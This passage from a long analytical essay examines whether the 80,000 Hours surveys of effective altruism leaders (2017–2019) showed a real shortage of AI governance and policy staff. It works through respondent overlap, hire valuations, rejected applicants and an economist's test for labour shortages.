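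However, many of the same people answered each year. To fill gaps in the 2018 sample, 80,000 Hours emailed the 2017 participants, and the 2018 and 2019 groups also overlapped substantially. The exact number of repeat respondents is unknown because the published lists give only employers, not names. Of the 17 employers listed in 2017, 16 appeared again in 2018 and supplied 28 of that year's 37 respondents. Ten employers had staff in all three surveys, and they supplied 23 of the 33 respondents in 2019.

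Asking someone the same question twice is a good way to find out whether they meant it the first time. It is a poor way to find out whether they were right. A standard formula shows how quickly the value of repetition disappears. If $k$ surveys are equally precise and the errors in any two of them have correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

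independent surveys. With three surveys and no correlation, the answer is three. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.5, and with 0.8 it is about 1.15. Nobody has measured the correlation for these surveys, but the errors that matter most here, such as a shared misjudgement about how many capable people were already heading into government, would carry over from year to year almost unchanged.

Earlier results could also have influenced new respondents, because 80,000 Hours published each set of results to an audience that included the next year's participants. It acknowledged in 2018 that the previous year's figures might have influenced how people valued recent hires, and the same could have happened when they chose skills. By then, anyone who followed the movement's career advice could have read that policy experts were in short supply.

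In a 2017 exchange with Reese about causes, Wiblin had agreed that people should beware of an "information cascade", in which each person adopts a view partly because others hold it, and so helps persuade the next. But he thought that anyone surprised by the leaders' views should move some way towards them, even without acting on them yet. Whether that is good advice depends on how many of the leaders had concluded independently that policy experts were needed, and the surveys included no question about how they had reached their views.

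## Did the surveys show a shortage of AI governance people in particular?

None of the surveys offered "AI governance" as an answer. Respondents who wanted more AI governance people had to pick something broader, most obviously "government and policy experts". But someone worried about pandemics, factory farming or foreign aid could have picked the same option without thinking of AI. The only option that mentioned AI was "machine learning / AI technical expertise", which describes people who build AI systems or do technical research on their safety.

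The policy option may also have missed some of the demand. An institute that wanted someone to study how states might compete over advanced AI could reasonably have ticked "generalist researchers" or, in 2018, "economists and other quantitative social scientists". The number of people who picked policy experts could therefore be higher or lower than the number who wanted AI governance people.

Some respondents wrote about political projects other than AI governance. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked which problems deserved priority beyond those covered by four charitable funds. The largest group of answers, seven, concerned politics, collective decision-making and coordination, and included lobbying, better public institutions and opposition to Donald Trump. None of the seven mentioned AI, but the question steered people away from it because the fund for the long-term future already covered it.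 A year later, 80,000 Hours asked respondents to propose new funds. One thought $400 given to a fund to reduce the risk of war between great powers would do as much good as $1,000 given to the community fund. Another put the figure at $800 for a fund to improve politics with the long term in mind. People with such projects in mind would also have had good reason to tick "government and policy experts".

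The evidence that respondents had AI in mind when they chose policy experts is mostly circumstantial. Many of them worked on the long-term future, and Rethink Charity noted that AI was among the causes to which the 2019 respondents would have given the largest shares of the movement's resources. It also reported that technical AI expertise received about 7% of the selections on each question that year, or roughly 12. In 2018, 19 people had picked it for EA as a whole. Demand for policy experts hardly changed over the same period. This contrast could mean that the policy answers had little to do with AI, or that some respondents had come to see AI as less of a technical problem and more of a political one. It could also just reflect a change in which guests were surveyed.

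In its 2018 report, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was "not clear" whether respondents who asked for policy experts wanted members of the movement to work in government, to work on policy at organisations outside the movement, or to found new policy organisations. These careers are very different, since a civil servant may need a security clearance and years of patience, while a founder needs donors and the ability to manage people. Founders were also a separate option on the list, and 14 people picked it for EA as a whole.

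A fourth possibility is that policy experts would advise the movement's existing organisations. In the 2016 survey by 80,000 Hours, the respondent who called policy the biggest gap wanted both people who knew about policy and people who worked on it. The same respondent listed AI risk researchers as a separate need, and so was not clearly asking for AI governance people.

### Why policy ranked high for the movement and low for its organisations

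In the 2018 survey, 23 people said EA as a whole would need more policy experts, but only seven said their own organisation would. LHarrison, a reader with a background in government and policy, asked about the difference under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), a forum post announcing the results. Julia Wise of CEA replied that, as she saw it, none of the existing organisations would want to hire policy experts themselves, but they would very much like to see people with an effective altruist approach working in government. "None" was too strong, given the seven, but her explanation that the jobs were elsewhere is the simplest available. 80,000 Hours had implied the same when it told another reader that the community-wide question was about the whole world.

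If this explanation is right, other skills whose main employers were outside the sample should show a similar gap, and some do. In 2018, 19 people picked technical AI expertise for EA as a whole and 11 picked it for their own organisation. In 2017, nine picked biologists for EA as a whole and two for their own organisation. By contrast, operations, which every organisation needs, had almost equal counts in 2018.

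Experts on the developing world and biologists are exceptions to this pattern. Most experts on the developing world also work outside effective altruist organisations, yet only three people picked them for EA as a whole in either year. The gap for biologists had disappeared by 2018, when three people picked them for the movement and four for their own organisation. Respondents had to think a skill was important, as well as useful elsewhere, for it to rank high on the community-wide question, and few of them prioritised global poverty.

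80,000 Hours had better evidence about government jobs than the survey could provide. In January 2019, it published a guide to careers in US AI policy, based on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers, as well as researchers and experts from foundations and nonprofits. The guide concluded that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant areas of AI policy. This was an estimate of how many people could usefully start on this path, not a count of unfilled AI governance jobs.

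In the discussion of agent18's analysis of talent constraints, one commenter who had doubted similar claims about Open Philanthropy accepted that US AI policy careers met the definition of a talent-constrained field. The evidence was a passage in which 80,000 Hours said that speakers at events it had attended complained about the government's lack of AI expertise, and that the Defense Department's new Joint AI Center was apparently looking to hire up to 200 people. The reported hiring does show demand from an actual employer. But the centre's main purpose was to help the armed forces adopt AI, so its demand for staff doesn't establish a shortage of people who worry about the long-term risks.

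Benjamin Todd later made a further case for jobs outside the movement, which he called the "outside institutions argument", in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). Even if effective altruism had very little money, a motivated person could get a salary from a government, university or foundation and work on the same problems there. An extra person could therefore achieve a good deal without using the movement's funds or management time. This would give leaders a reason to want more policy people even if they had no vacancies for them.

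Another possible explanation for the gap is that leaders knew more about their own vacancies than about needs elsewhere. One commenter on the 2018 results doubted that managers knew what their field as a whole would soon need, and suggested that 80,000 Hours might be a better judge. The commenter gave the example of operations staff, a shortage that 80,000 Hours and CEA seemed to have spotted and responded to by steering people towards the jobs. As far as the commenter recalled, the other organisations that benefited had not done much to solve it themselves. 80,000 Hours replied that the survey was only one part of the research behind its advice.

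The commenter's doubt is reasonable, but ignorance alone would not produce this gap. People guessing about the world's needs would probably have scattered their picks or assumed that everyone else needed what they needed. The respondents picked policy because they shared a belief about it. The survey may even have understated the gap. 80,000 Hours reported that, on one question about a larger pool of applicants, some people considered only the benefit to their own organisation, when 80,000 Hours had meant the benefit to the whole world. Anyone who misread the skills question in the same way would have been less likely to pick policy for EA as a whole.

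Few of the respondents' organisations employed policy staff, which by itself would keep the own-organisation count low. Respondents who employed people to work on AI governance mostly employed researchers, and may have reported their need for more of them under research.

Rethink Charity's survey of the wider movement gives some idea of the supply. About one in ten respondents had experience in government or policy, but the survey did not measure how many of them knew anything about AI. The share was highest in Australia, at 14.5%, but Australian officials cannot easily take sensitive jobs in Washington. Interest was more common than experience. Of the 688 people who planned to work at an effective altruist organisation, 242 were also considering think tanks, lobbying or advocacy, their most common second choice.

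The gap is therefore good evidence that leaders thought the important policy jobs were outside their own organisations, but much weaker evidence that those jobs were hard to fill. It also doesn't show how many of those jobs concerned AI.

### The price of five recruits

One question in the 2018 survey did name AI governance jobs. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay, that day, to add someone to the community immediately. It described five people:

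- someone able to get a job on a strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI;
- someone who could become a senior security staffer in the US government, in a post related to AI;
- someone able to get a job doing technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI;
- someone able to get a policy research role at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working to prevent global biological catastrophes;
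- a generally very capable person who was worried about catastrophic risks, spoke good Chinese, had lived in China for two years and was about to start a master's in public policy there on a prestigious scholarship.

Eighteen people answered, fewer than half of the sample and the lowest number for any question in the survey.

| Recruit | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
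| AI strategy researcher | $3.95m | $190,000 | $1.43m | $10m |
| Senior US security staffer (AI) | $11.83m | $450,000 | $2.5m | $21.5m |
| AI technical safety researcher | $3.29m | $350,000 | $2.5m | $8.2m |
| Health security policy researcher | $1.6m | $250,000 | $950,000 | $3.8m |
| China specialist | $2.13m | $70,000 | $1m | $5.9m |

The second row of the online table is missing its label. The other four rows follow the order given in the question, so the second must be the security staffer.

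Judged by the mean, the staffer was worth 3.6 times as much as the technical researcher. At the median the two were equal, at $2.5 million. The difference comes from a few very large answers, and the published figures are enough to show how much these mattered. If all 18 people priced the staffer, their answers added up to

$$18 \times \$11.83\text{m} \approx \$213\text{m}$$

None of the nine lowest answers can have been above the median, so together they came to at most

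$$9 \times \$2.5\text{m} = \$22.5\text{m}$$

The nine highest answers therefore made up at least $190 million, or 89% of the total. The same calculation for the technical researcher gives at least 62%. At most two people can have valued the staffer above the 90th percentile of $21.5 million, but two answers far above that would have been enough to raise the mean. The staffer's 10th percentile was also higher, at $450,000 compared with $350,000 for the researcher, but with 18 respondents that figure depends on the two or three lowest answers.

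The claim that leaders valued a senior AI official far above a technical researcher therefore depends on whether one uses the median answer or the highest ones. The highest answers may reflect real knowledge. A respondent might have known, for example, that a particular White House job could shape a treaty on AI, and using the median would discard that knowledge. But there is no way to tell from the survey whether a high answer came from someone like this or from someone who typed a large number in a hurry.

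The strategy researcher's position also depends on the choice of average. The mean was 20% higher than for the technical researcher, but the median was 43% lower. The median for the other AI governance recruit was only level with the technical researcher's, so the medians weaken the case that the survey shows a special need for AI governance.

The comparison with biosecurity is more favourable to AI. The AI strategy researcher and the health security researcher would both study policy at an established institution, and the median valuation was about 50% higher for the AI researcher. This is some evidence that leaders considered AI particularly important among policy areas. But the order reverses at the 10th percentile, where the health security researcher was valued at $250,000 and the AI strategy researcher at $190,000.

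Respondents were putting a price on one more person, so anyone who thought the government already had enough staff of this kind should have given a low figure. A high figure is therefore some evidence of scarcity, but it could equally reflect a belief that the job was extremely influential. In that case, a slightly better person would be worth millions even if good candidates were easy to find. The question also assumed that the recruit could get the job, so no one estimated the value of a student who hoped to become a senior security official in twenty years.

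80,000 Hours called the results difficult to interpret. The answers depended heavily on how respondents read the question and what they thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some might have assumed that the payment would reduce that year's grants to effective altruism and longtermist work. Others might have thought of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", which could go to global health thirty years later. A respondent who valued longtermist grants highly would name a much smaller sum on the first assumption than on the second, even with the same opinion of the recruit. The fiftyfold range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for the strategy researcher may come as much from these differing assumptions as from disagreement about AI.

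80,000 Hours also warned against comparing these prices directly with what organisations said about their recent hires. The question about hires covered three years of a person's work, whereas this one added someone who would otherwise not have been in the community at all, so the figures ought to be higher. How much higher depends on how strongly respondents preferred people now to people later. In another question, the median respondent considered one good hire now equal to two such people arriving two years later, which implies an annual discount rate $r$ of 41%:

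$$(1+r)^2 = 2, \qquad r \approx 0.41$$

At that rate, if a person is equally useful every year, the first three years account for most of the value of a long career:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.41^3} \approx 0.64$$

A permanent addition would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much as three years of work. 80,000 Hours made the same point without the arithmetic, but it had little confidence in the discount rates either. It concluded only that respondents thought recruiting such people would be worth a lot of money to a donor who shared their aims.

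### The people 80,000 Hours said AI work lacked

In November 2018, a month after releasing the survey, 80,000 Hours described the need much more precisely. Its *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) used AI as its example of a field short of particular skills, and named four kinds of people whose scarcity was holding the work back. Two of these were machine learning researchers who understood the long-term issues, especially those who could do field-defining work, and operations staff who understood the same issues and could run a small nonprofit or an academic institute.

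The other two belonged to AI governance. One was "strategy and policy researchers able to do disentanglement research in pre-paradigmatic fields". A field is pre-paradigmatic when its researchers have not yet agreed on its basic concepts, questions and methods. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Disentanglement research*, Carrick Flynn coined the term in 2017 for the work of sorting out ideas and questions in such a field, and gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of someone good at it. The question "How should governments prepare for advanced AI?" is too vague to research directly, so somebody first has to break it into questions that a lawyer or an economist could answer, such as whether a country could check that a rival was keeping to an agreement on AI.

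The remaining group was people with enough policy expertise and career standing to work in influential government positions who also knew about the issue and were dedicated to it. Washington had plenty of people with the expertise and standing, but few of them had that knowledge and dedication.

These descriptions are much more useful than "government and policy experts", but they are 80,000 Hours' own judgement. It gave no numbers for any of the four groups, and the survey's list of skills did not distinguish disentanglement researchers from other researchers. Its claim that its recent survey had shown policy roles to be "highly valued" was better supported, since the survey had at least included questions about value.

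The two governance groups also faced different job markets. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review that 80,000 Hours was still updating in December 2021, counted perhaps 20 to 50 full-time researchers on technical AI safety but only a handful of people working on strategy or policy with a long-term perspective. Brundage's guide had similarly said that policy and strategy were just as important as the technical work and had become relatively more neglected. But a field can have few workers because it has few jobs. The career review described a lack of mentors and positions in research, and said that until recently newcomers had needed to become one of the top 30 or so people in the field fairly quickly. It advised people who could not get a research post to keep building their expertise or to concentrate on policy positions, which could absorb hundreds.

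A merely good researcher might therefore have found nowhere to work in 2018, while an extra official might have found plenty of jobs but waited years for one that involved advanced AI. Neither of the two people the review gave as examples of successful careers had started out in government. Ben Garfinkel, by then acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale. Helen Toner, who helped to build the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had gone from consulting to research at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and then to Beijing to learn about AI in China. A leader who wanted to hire either of them early in their careers would probably have ticked "generalist researchers" in the survey.

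## If hires were worth millions, why were good applicants turned away?

The ranking of skills was only part of the evidence that effective altruism was short of people. 80,000 Hours also asked leaders whether their organisations were held back more by a lack of people or a lack of money, and how much money would make up for losing a colleague. Their answers implied that good staff were extremely scarce. Yet these organisations turned away many applicants with excellent records. Few of the jobs were in AI governance, but the same leaders were also judging the demand for policy experts. If they misjudged scarcity in the labour market where they did the hiring, there is less reason to trust their judgement of how many policy experts were needed in Washington.

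### What leaders said about people and money

In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked respondents to rate how far talent and funding constrained their organisations, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding, compared with 2.6 and 1.1 a year earlier. For 2019, agent18 reported ratings of 3 for talent and 1 for funding, apparently out of 5. A rating of 3 has no fixed meaning, and leaders disagreed a good deal. Many also rated both constraints fairly low, and 80,000 Hours thought this might mean their organisations lacked ideas or managers instead.

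Answers to the 2017 question about doubling funding or applicants also favoured applicants. Among the 18 people who answered, the median estimate was that an organisation would do 28% more good over three years with twice the funding and 40% more with twice the "quality-adjusted" pool of applicants. At the 10th percentile the figures were 4% and 22%, so the least enthusiastic respondents saw little use for more money but still wanted better applicants. The comparison is not quite fair, because twice the funding has a clear meaning, while twice the pool could mean twice as many applicants or much better ones. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people may have interpreted it in different ways.

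The most striking numbers came from a question 80,000 Hours asked in 2018. Respondents had to consider a typical recent senior or junior hire and say how much money they would need to receive that day to be indifferent about that person having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years.

| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
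| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1m | $8.2m | $19m |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3m | $7.4m | $20m |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3m | $1m |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05m | $3.21m |

In the 2018 survey, nine respondents valued a senior hire at $10 million or more, and seven valued a junior hire at $1 million or more. For both kinds of hire, the 90th percentile answer was more than fifty times the 10th.

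A few very large answers pulled up the means. In its original 2017 report, 80,000 Hours gave a mean of $7.6 million for senior hires, or $3.6 million without one outlier. If 24 people answered, the outlier must have been about

$$24 \times \$7.6\text{m} - 23 \times \$3.6\text{m} \approx \$100\text{m}$$

The medians are more reliable, but they also changed a lot. The median for senior hires tripled in a year, though 80,000 Hours described the answers as very similar. The wording of the question had also changed. In 2017 respondents imagined that the person had not been available to hire for another three years, but in 2018 they imagined losing someone they had already trained.

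The typical senior hires were directors of operations or research, chief executives and founders. The junior ones were research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers. These figures therefore don't directly cover policy experts, whom 80,000 Hours included only in its separate question about five recruits.

### Employers with more good applicants than jobs

The 2018 results surprised Peter Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Charity and its research group, Rethink Priorities. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), he wrote that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down senior applicants he would have loved to hire. Money, management time and a fear of growing too quickly limited his hiring. To explain the difference, he thought he might be less picky than other employers, but he doubted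 that he was better at attracting applicants or was overrating the ones he had.

Jon Behar reported much the same from The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to the global poor. He wrote that money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor" and that the charity could get good candidates if it had more. Differences in cause may explain part of this. Hurford suggested that his groups might attract different applicants because they did not put the long-term future overwhelmingly first, and 80,000 Hours thought global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks.

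That explanation does not work for Open Philanthropy, which had plenty of money and supplied more respondents to the 2018 survey than any other organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed its 2018 recruitment of research analysts, wrote that it had rejected "tons of applicants with quite impressive resumes". He thought the talent base was strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to deploy it was weak. agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* reports that Open Philanthropy hired all five analysts it had set out to hire. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a smaller group, also found the researcher and the operations person it was looking for.

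Muehlhauser was replying to *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which an applicant published under a pseudonym in early 2019. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications, but applied for 20 positions without receiving an offer. The positions all concerned the long-term future, building the movement or related work such as grant-making. The applicant withdrew from three. Of the other 17, one employer decided not to hire anybody and another never replied. The applications took the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for a research programme at FHI, and only four of the 20 processes included any pay.

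One of the 20 was project manager for FHI's AI governance group, and the applicant reached the final interview. So at least one AI governance employer had a choice of good candidates. But the job was administrative, so this is little evidence of how many people could do the research.

The applicant knew several others with similar records who had made at least five applications and failed every time. A story like this naturally draws replies from people with the same experience, but two of the commenters who gave detailed figures had succeeded. One had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and received several offers, including one from the FHI programme, but stressed the advantages of having more than $10,000 in savings and parents to move back in with. The other spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus a 60-hour paid trial at CEA, and got a job there.

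### What the 2019 EA Survey added

In its survey of the wider movement, Rethink Charity counted 607 "candidates", people who had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one. Only 207 respondents currently worked at one, so there were about three candidates for every existing employee.

Most of those employees were not about to leave, so the ratio of candidates to vacancies was much higher. In May 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* estimated that the organisations it surveyed had 20 to 40 openings a year between them. With 607 candidates, that is about 15 to 30 per opening. This figure is rough, because some candidates were planning for later years and some people who wanted these jobs did not take the survey.

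The competition also affected how people saw the movement. Of 1,756 people who answered a question about barriers to getting more involved, 29% said there were too few suitable jobs and 23% said EA jobs were too hard to get. About a fifth of those planning to work at an EA organisation listed no other career path.

Rethink Charity also looked at which applicants had gone on to work at an EA organisation. People with advanced degrees were more likely to have applied, but among applicants, no degree was clearly associated with having worked at one. Applicants who had organised an EA event or belonged to the movement's online forum were more likely to have worked at one. The sample of 309 was too small to detect modest effects, and some people may have joined the forum because of their jobs. Still, the pattern fits the idea that employers wanted familiarity with the movement as well as general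 ability.

Rethink Charity had inferred the possible surplus of policy candidates by comparing candidates' skills with those of past and present staff. The same comparison suggested a surplus of machine learning experience and a shortage of management experience, which 31% of these staff had but only 21% of candidates did. Rethink Charity did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, because so many categories were small.

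Both surpluses would make sense if people had heard that the movement needed their skills and then applied to the employers they knew best. The survey had no comparable figures on how many members were applying for government jobs.

Status may have contributed to this. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), one reader worried that advice to join a large organisation such as the government could feel like failure to people who had been told that EA was short of talent. Another agreed that members associated being an effective altruist with doing approved work, ideally at an EA organisation. If they were right, the message about talent could have discouraged some people from taking the government jobs that leaders wanted them to take.

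### How the prices could be so high

80,000 Hours published that forum post three days after announcing the 2018 results, and returned to the problem in May 2019. It thought the leaders had quite probably made mistakes. Most of them had spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and they could easily picture the loss of a colleague but not everything they might do with a few million dollars. They also had a motive to think highly of the people they had chosen. 80,000 Hours noted that other errors could have made the estimates too low, since leaders might forget that a junior employee could later become a manager or do valuable work elsewhere.

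It did not think the figures were absurd. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years. This shows how a small organisation can place a high value on one person, though not that a typical hire makes such a difference.

The value an organisation places on a hire also depends on how good the alternatives are. 80,000 Hours expected large differences between the best candidate and the next, especially for jobs that required rare skills, and showed how the cost of management could magnify them. If each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year, and candidates A, B and C would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, then A adds a net $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. A's output is only 36% higher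 than B's, but A is worth five times as much to the organisation. An employer in this position would be very happy to hire A, but might reasonably leave the job empty if only C applied.

Such differences can explain why people who had already proved themselves were valued so highly. They explain less well how employers chose among applicants, because employers often could not see the differences. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy usually did not have a good idea of which research analysts would fit until about two months into an in-person trial. An employer might value a successful analyst at millions but have had little reason to prefer that person to the runner-up when making the offer.

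Easy fundraising could raise the valuations even if talented people weren't scarce. An organisation that can already raise all the money it can use has little use for more, so it will demand an enormous donation before it agrees to lose an employee. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to better causes, but 80,000 Hours suspected that they often hadn't. If so, a high answer reflects the organisation's funding more than the employee's value.

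Hiring also takes up senior staff's time. They have to find, test and train each new person, who may turn out to be unsuitable after more than a year. The leaders had put dollar values on colleagues who had already been through this process. 80,000 Hours added that the organisations were small, mostly with fewer than 30 staff, and could take on only a few people at a time without losing their cohesion. Managers also feared that one disgruntled employee could undo the work of several good ones, and new staff needed long supervision before anyone trusted them with important tasks. Some organisations held unusual moral views and felt they could not rely on common sense to keep a newcomer in agreement with everyone else.

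These reasons explain why organisations hired slowly, but they also weaken the case for working at one instead of donating. A reader who had recruited for an employer outside the movement made this objection. Someone who earns to give does not take up a manager's time or need to win anybody's trust. If hiring is a heavy burden on an organisation, anyone comparing a hire with a donation should first subtract that burden from the hire's value.

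Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours offered a simple model in reply. An organisation spends $1 million a year and creates $10 million of value. An extra employee who adds another $1 million raises its impact by only 10%, so its managers may have better things to do than recruit, even though the employee is worth a lot. The reader answered that the managers' lost time then had to be part of the sum. If they could have created $950,000 by doing something else, the employee adds only

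$$\$1{,}000{,}000 - \$950{,}000 = \$50{,}000$$

On those figures, a person who could donate $100,000 a year would do more good by donating than by joining an EA organisation. Todd agreed that the cost of hiring was a reason against joining, but expected that leaders had already partly accounted for their own time in their answers. The reader doubted this, having found that leaders tended to lower their figures or add caveats when pressed.

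Robert Wiblin, who had written the question, thought that about half the costs of hiring had already been incurred by the time someone received an offer. He conceded that asking about existing staff was probably a mistake, because their value differed from that of future hires more than most readers realised. By May 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising people not to rely on the figures when choosing a career. It drafted a new question in which a genie offers respondents either money for any cause they like or a new applicant who is as far ahead of the next best as their last hire had seemed to be. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* eventually asked for the value of a first-choice candidate over the second choice.

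### What happens to the runner-up

A person's impact in a job also depends on what would have happened if they had not applied. On 24 October 2018 a commenter called AGB illustrated this with two candidates for one job. After all costs, A would create $500,000 of value a year and B would create $400,000.

On the simplest view, A's application is worth $100,000 a year, because B would otherwise have done the job almost as well. A should therefore take the job if the alternative is donating $50,000 a year, but not if A could donate $150,000. By 2018 the leading organisations tended to reason differently. When A gets the job, B is free to do something else, and if that is nearly as valuable as the job, A's application adds nearly the full $500,000. With $w$ for the yearly value of what B does instead, the value of A's application is

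$$V = \$500{,}000 - \$400{,}000 + w$$

If B finds equally valuable work, $w$ is $400,000 and $V$ is $500,000. If B finds nothing useful to do, $V$ falls to $100,000. If B keeps an ordinary job and donates $50,000, $V$ is $150,000.

The example also shows how Hurford and the survey respondents could have disagreed less than they appeared to. The employer gains only $100,000 from A applying, so it should not give up more than that to attract A. Someone concerned with the whole movement might be willing to give up $500,000, as long as B's talents do not go to waste.

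AGB had come to doubt that proviso, and thought B would more likely than not either be unemployed for a long time or stay in an ordinary job and donate fairly little. AGB wrote that many strong candidates for junior jobs were already waiting, so a new candidate added only the difference in value between them and the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired. Hurford agreed, and added that someone who narrowly misses one job may keep narrowly missing others, and that a long search can discourage people.

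Even if B finds another good job, B may displace a third candidate there, so $w$ stays close to $400,000 only if B does work that would otherwise not get done, or that somebody would have done much worse. A shortage of AI governance people in government would make this more likely. A runner-up for a post at an AI governance institute might still have a large impact as an official in a role where hardly anyone understood the risks. If no such role was available, the simplest view would be closer to the truth. The value of another applicant depends on whether the shortage exists, so using the high values as evidence for the shortage would be circular.

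### Nine clarifications

In November 2018, between its two attempts to explain the prices, 80,000 Hours published a list of nine misconceptions about "talent gaps" and accepted part of the blame for them. Its corrections were as follows:

1. Fields lack particular skills, not talent in general.
2. Bottlenecks are a matter of degree, and donations still help in a field that mainly needs people.
3. An organisation can lack both money and skills, or neither.
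4. Needs differ from one problem to another.
5. Many of the jobs are in universities, policy and companies, which could absorb far more people than EA organisations could.
6. An organisation can value its recent hires highly without making recruitment its top priority.
7. A skill bottleneck does not make it easy to get a job.
8. Higher salaries do not always remove a bottleneck.
9. Bottlenecks can change quickly.

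In its seventh point, 80,000 Hours calculated that because a typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3% to 30%. It also argued that a talent gap often exists because the need is so specific. A reported gap may therefore be a sign that most people cannot fill it, which is nearly the opposite of what many readers had understood.

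Under the ninth point, 80,000 Hours reported that some positions had recently attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart, though the same positions would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier. 80,000 Hours saw this as a sign of progress. It was also evidence that the shortage had eased in at least part of the market, although leaders' answers had appeared to show only a month earlier that it was as bad as ever.

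One reader of 80,000 Hours' October post had distinguished between senior and junior roles, which fits this evidence better than a general shortage does. The reader thought longtermist organisations would take almost everyone good enough for senior roles, such as running a research group, but that very few people were. Junior roles had many more able candidates than places, because each newcomer needed supervision and nobody could supervise dozens of people. Telling everyone that the movement was short of talent could therefore lead a promising 23-year-old consultant to give up a career and become what the reader called an "EA perennial applicant". The reader suggested publishing the number of applicants for each place, and having some people invest in fields that might become important later, such as international relations.

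The distinction matters for AI governance because the field was young. An experienced researcher who could lead a team would have created openings for several juniors, while another junior would have competed for the existing ones. 80,000 Hours asked about senior and junior hires separately, but the list of skills had a single entry for policy experts at every level.

### An economist's test for a shortage

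Economists had argued about similar claims in the 1950s, when American employers complained of a lack of engineers and scientists. *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958), a RAND Corporation study, examined whether there was a shortage and in what sense one could exist. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) points out that there is still no single accepted definition, but defines an occupational shortage as a sustained market imbalance.

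Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gave a practical sign of one: unfilled vacancies. Firms want to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. In the standard theory they then raise wages until the shortage disappears. Arrow explained how it could last for years anyway, an idea that Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, applied to engineers and scientists. His model has many linked markets, but one is enough to show how it works. Let $X$ be the number of workers employers want minus the number available, and let pay $p$ rise in proportion to it:

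$$\frac{dp}{dt} = kX$$

Here $k$ measures how quickly employers react. Suppose that demand grows by $e$ workers a year, and that each unit increase in pay closes the gap by $m$ workers, because it attracts some people and puts off some employers. Then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = e - mkX$$

The shortage grows until it reaches $e/(mk)$ and stays there as long as demand keeps growing, while pay continues to rise. If employers are slow to raise pay, $k$ is small and the shortage is large.

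This could well describe effective altruism after 2014. 80,000 Hours wrote that new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had caused a spike in demand for certain key people, and that supply could not keep up. The theory therefore allows for a long shortage, but we should then see jobs staying empty at the going rate and pay continuing to rise.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and whether they would raise salaries. It published 16 answers. Five said that existing staff would resent better-paid newcomers or would need a raise too. Two said there were hardly any suitable people. Another said the main difficulty was training newcomers and learning to trust them, not a lack of people with potential. One argued that higher pay would do little to attract the best candidates because they were also the most altruistic. Others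 would have raised salaries or spent more on recruiting.

The concern about existing staff is a good reason to raise pay slowly. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid employees that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. Its total pay would rise from 10 to 12.1 times the old salary, so the new person would cost 2.1 old salaries.

But this is a small sum compared with the prices the leaders had named. One of the 16 guessed that a 50% raise would win over one more candidate in ten and increase total costs by about 30%. For an organisation with a budget of $1 million that wants to hire three people a year, that means spending an extra $300,000 a year to gain one person roughly every three years and four months:

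$$\$300{,}000 \times \frac{10}{3} = \$1\text{m per extra hire}$$

That would be too much for a junior employee worth $450,000, the 2018 median, but a bargain for a senior one worth $3 million. Leaders who believed their own figures for senior staff should have been raising senior salaries sharply, unless they thought no salary would get them the right person. Their reluctance to do so suggests that many either thought this or had given figures they would not have acted on.

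By Arrow's test, the evidence for junior jobs at EA organisations points to a surplus of applicants, because employers filled their posts at the pay they offered and turned good people away. A shortage of senior staff is more plausible, since a search could take years, but 80,000 Hours did not publish how many senior posts were empty or what those posts paid. Behar suggested in May 2019 that future surveys should ask organisations how hard each kind of role was to fill and how their pay compared with the market.

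The surveys did not provide this information for AI governance either. Most of the jobs that leaders apparently had in mind were in governments, and the surveyed organisations did not control the vacancies or the pay there. Someone would have had to apply Arrow's test by asking government departments which AI posts they had advertised and failed to fill. Even a long list of empty posts would not have shown a shortage of officials dedicated to reducing the long-term risks, because a department that did not look for that dedication would not have reported a lack of it.

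## Can a ranking of careers be drawn from such answers?

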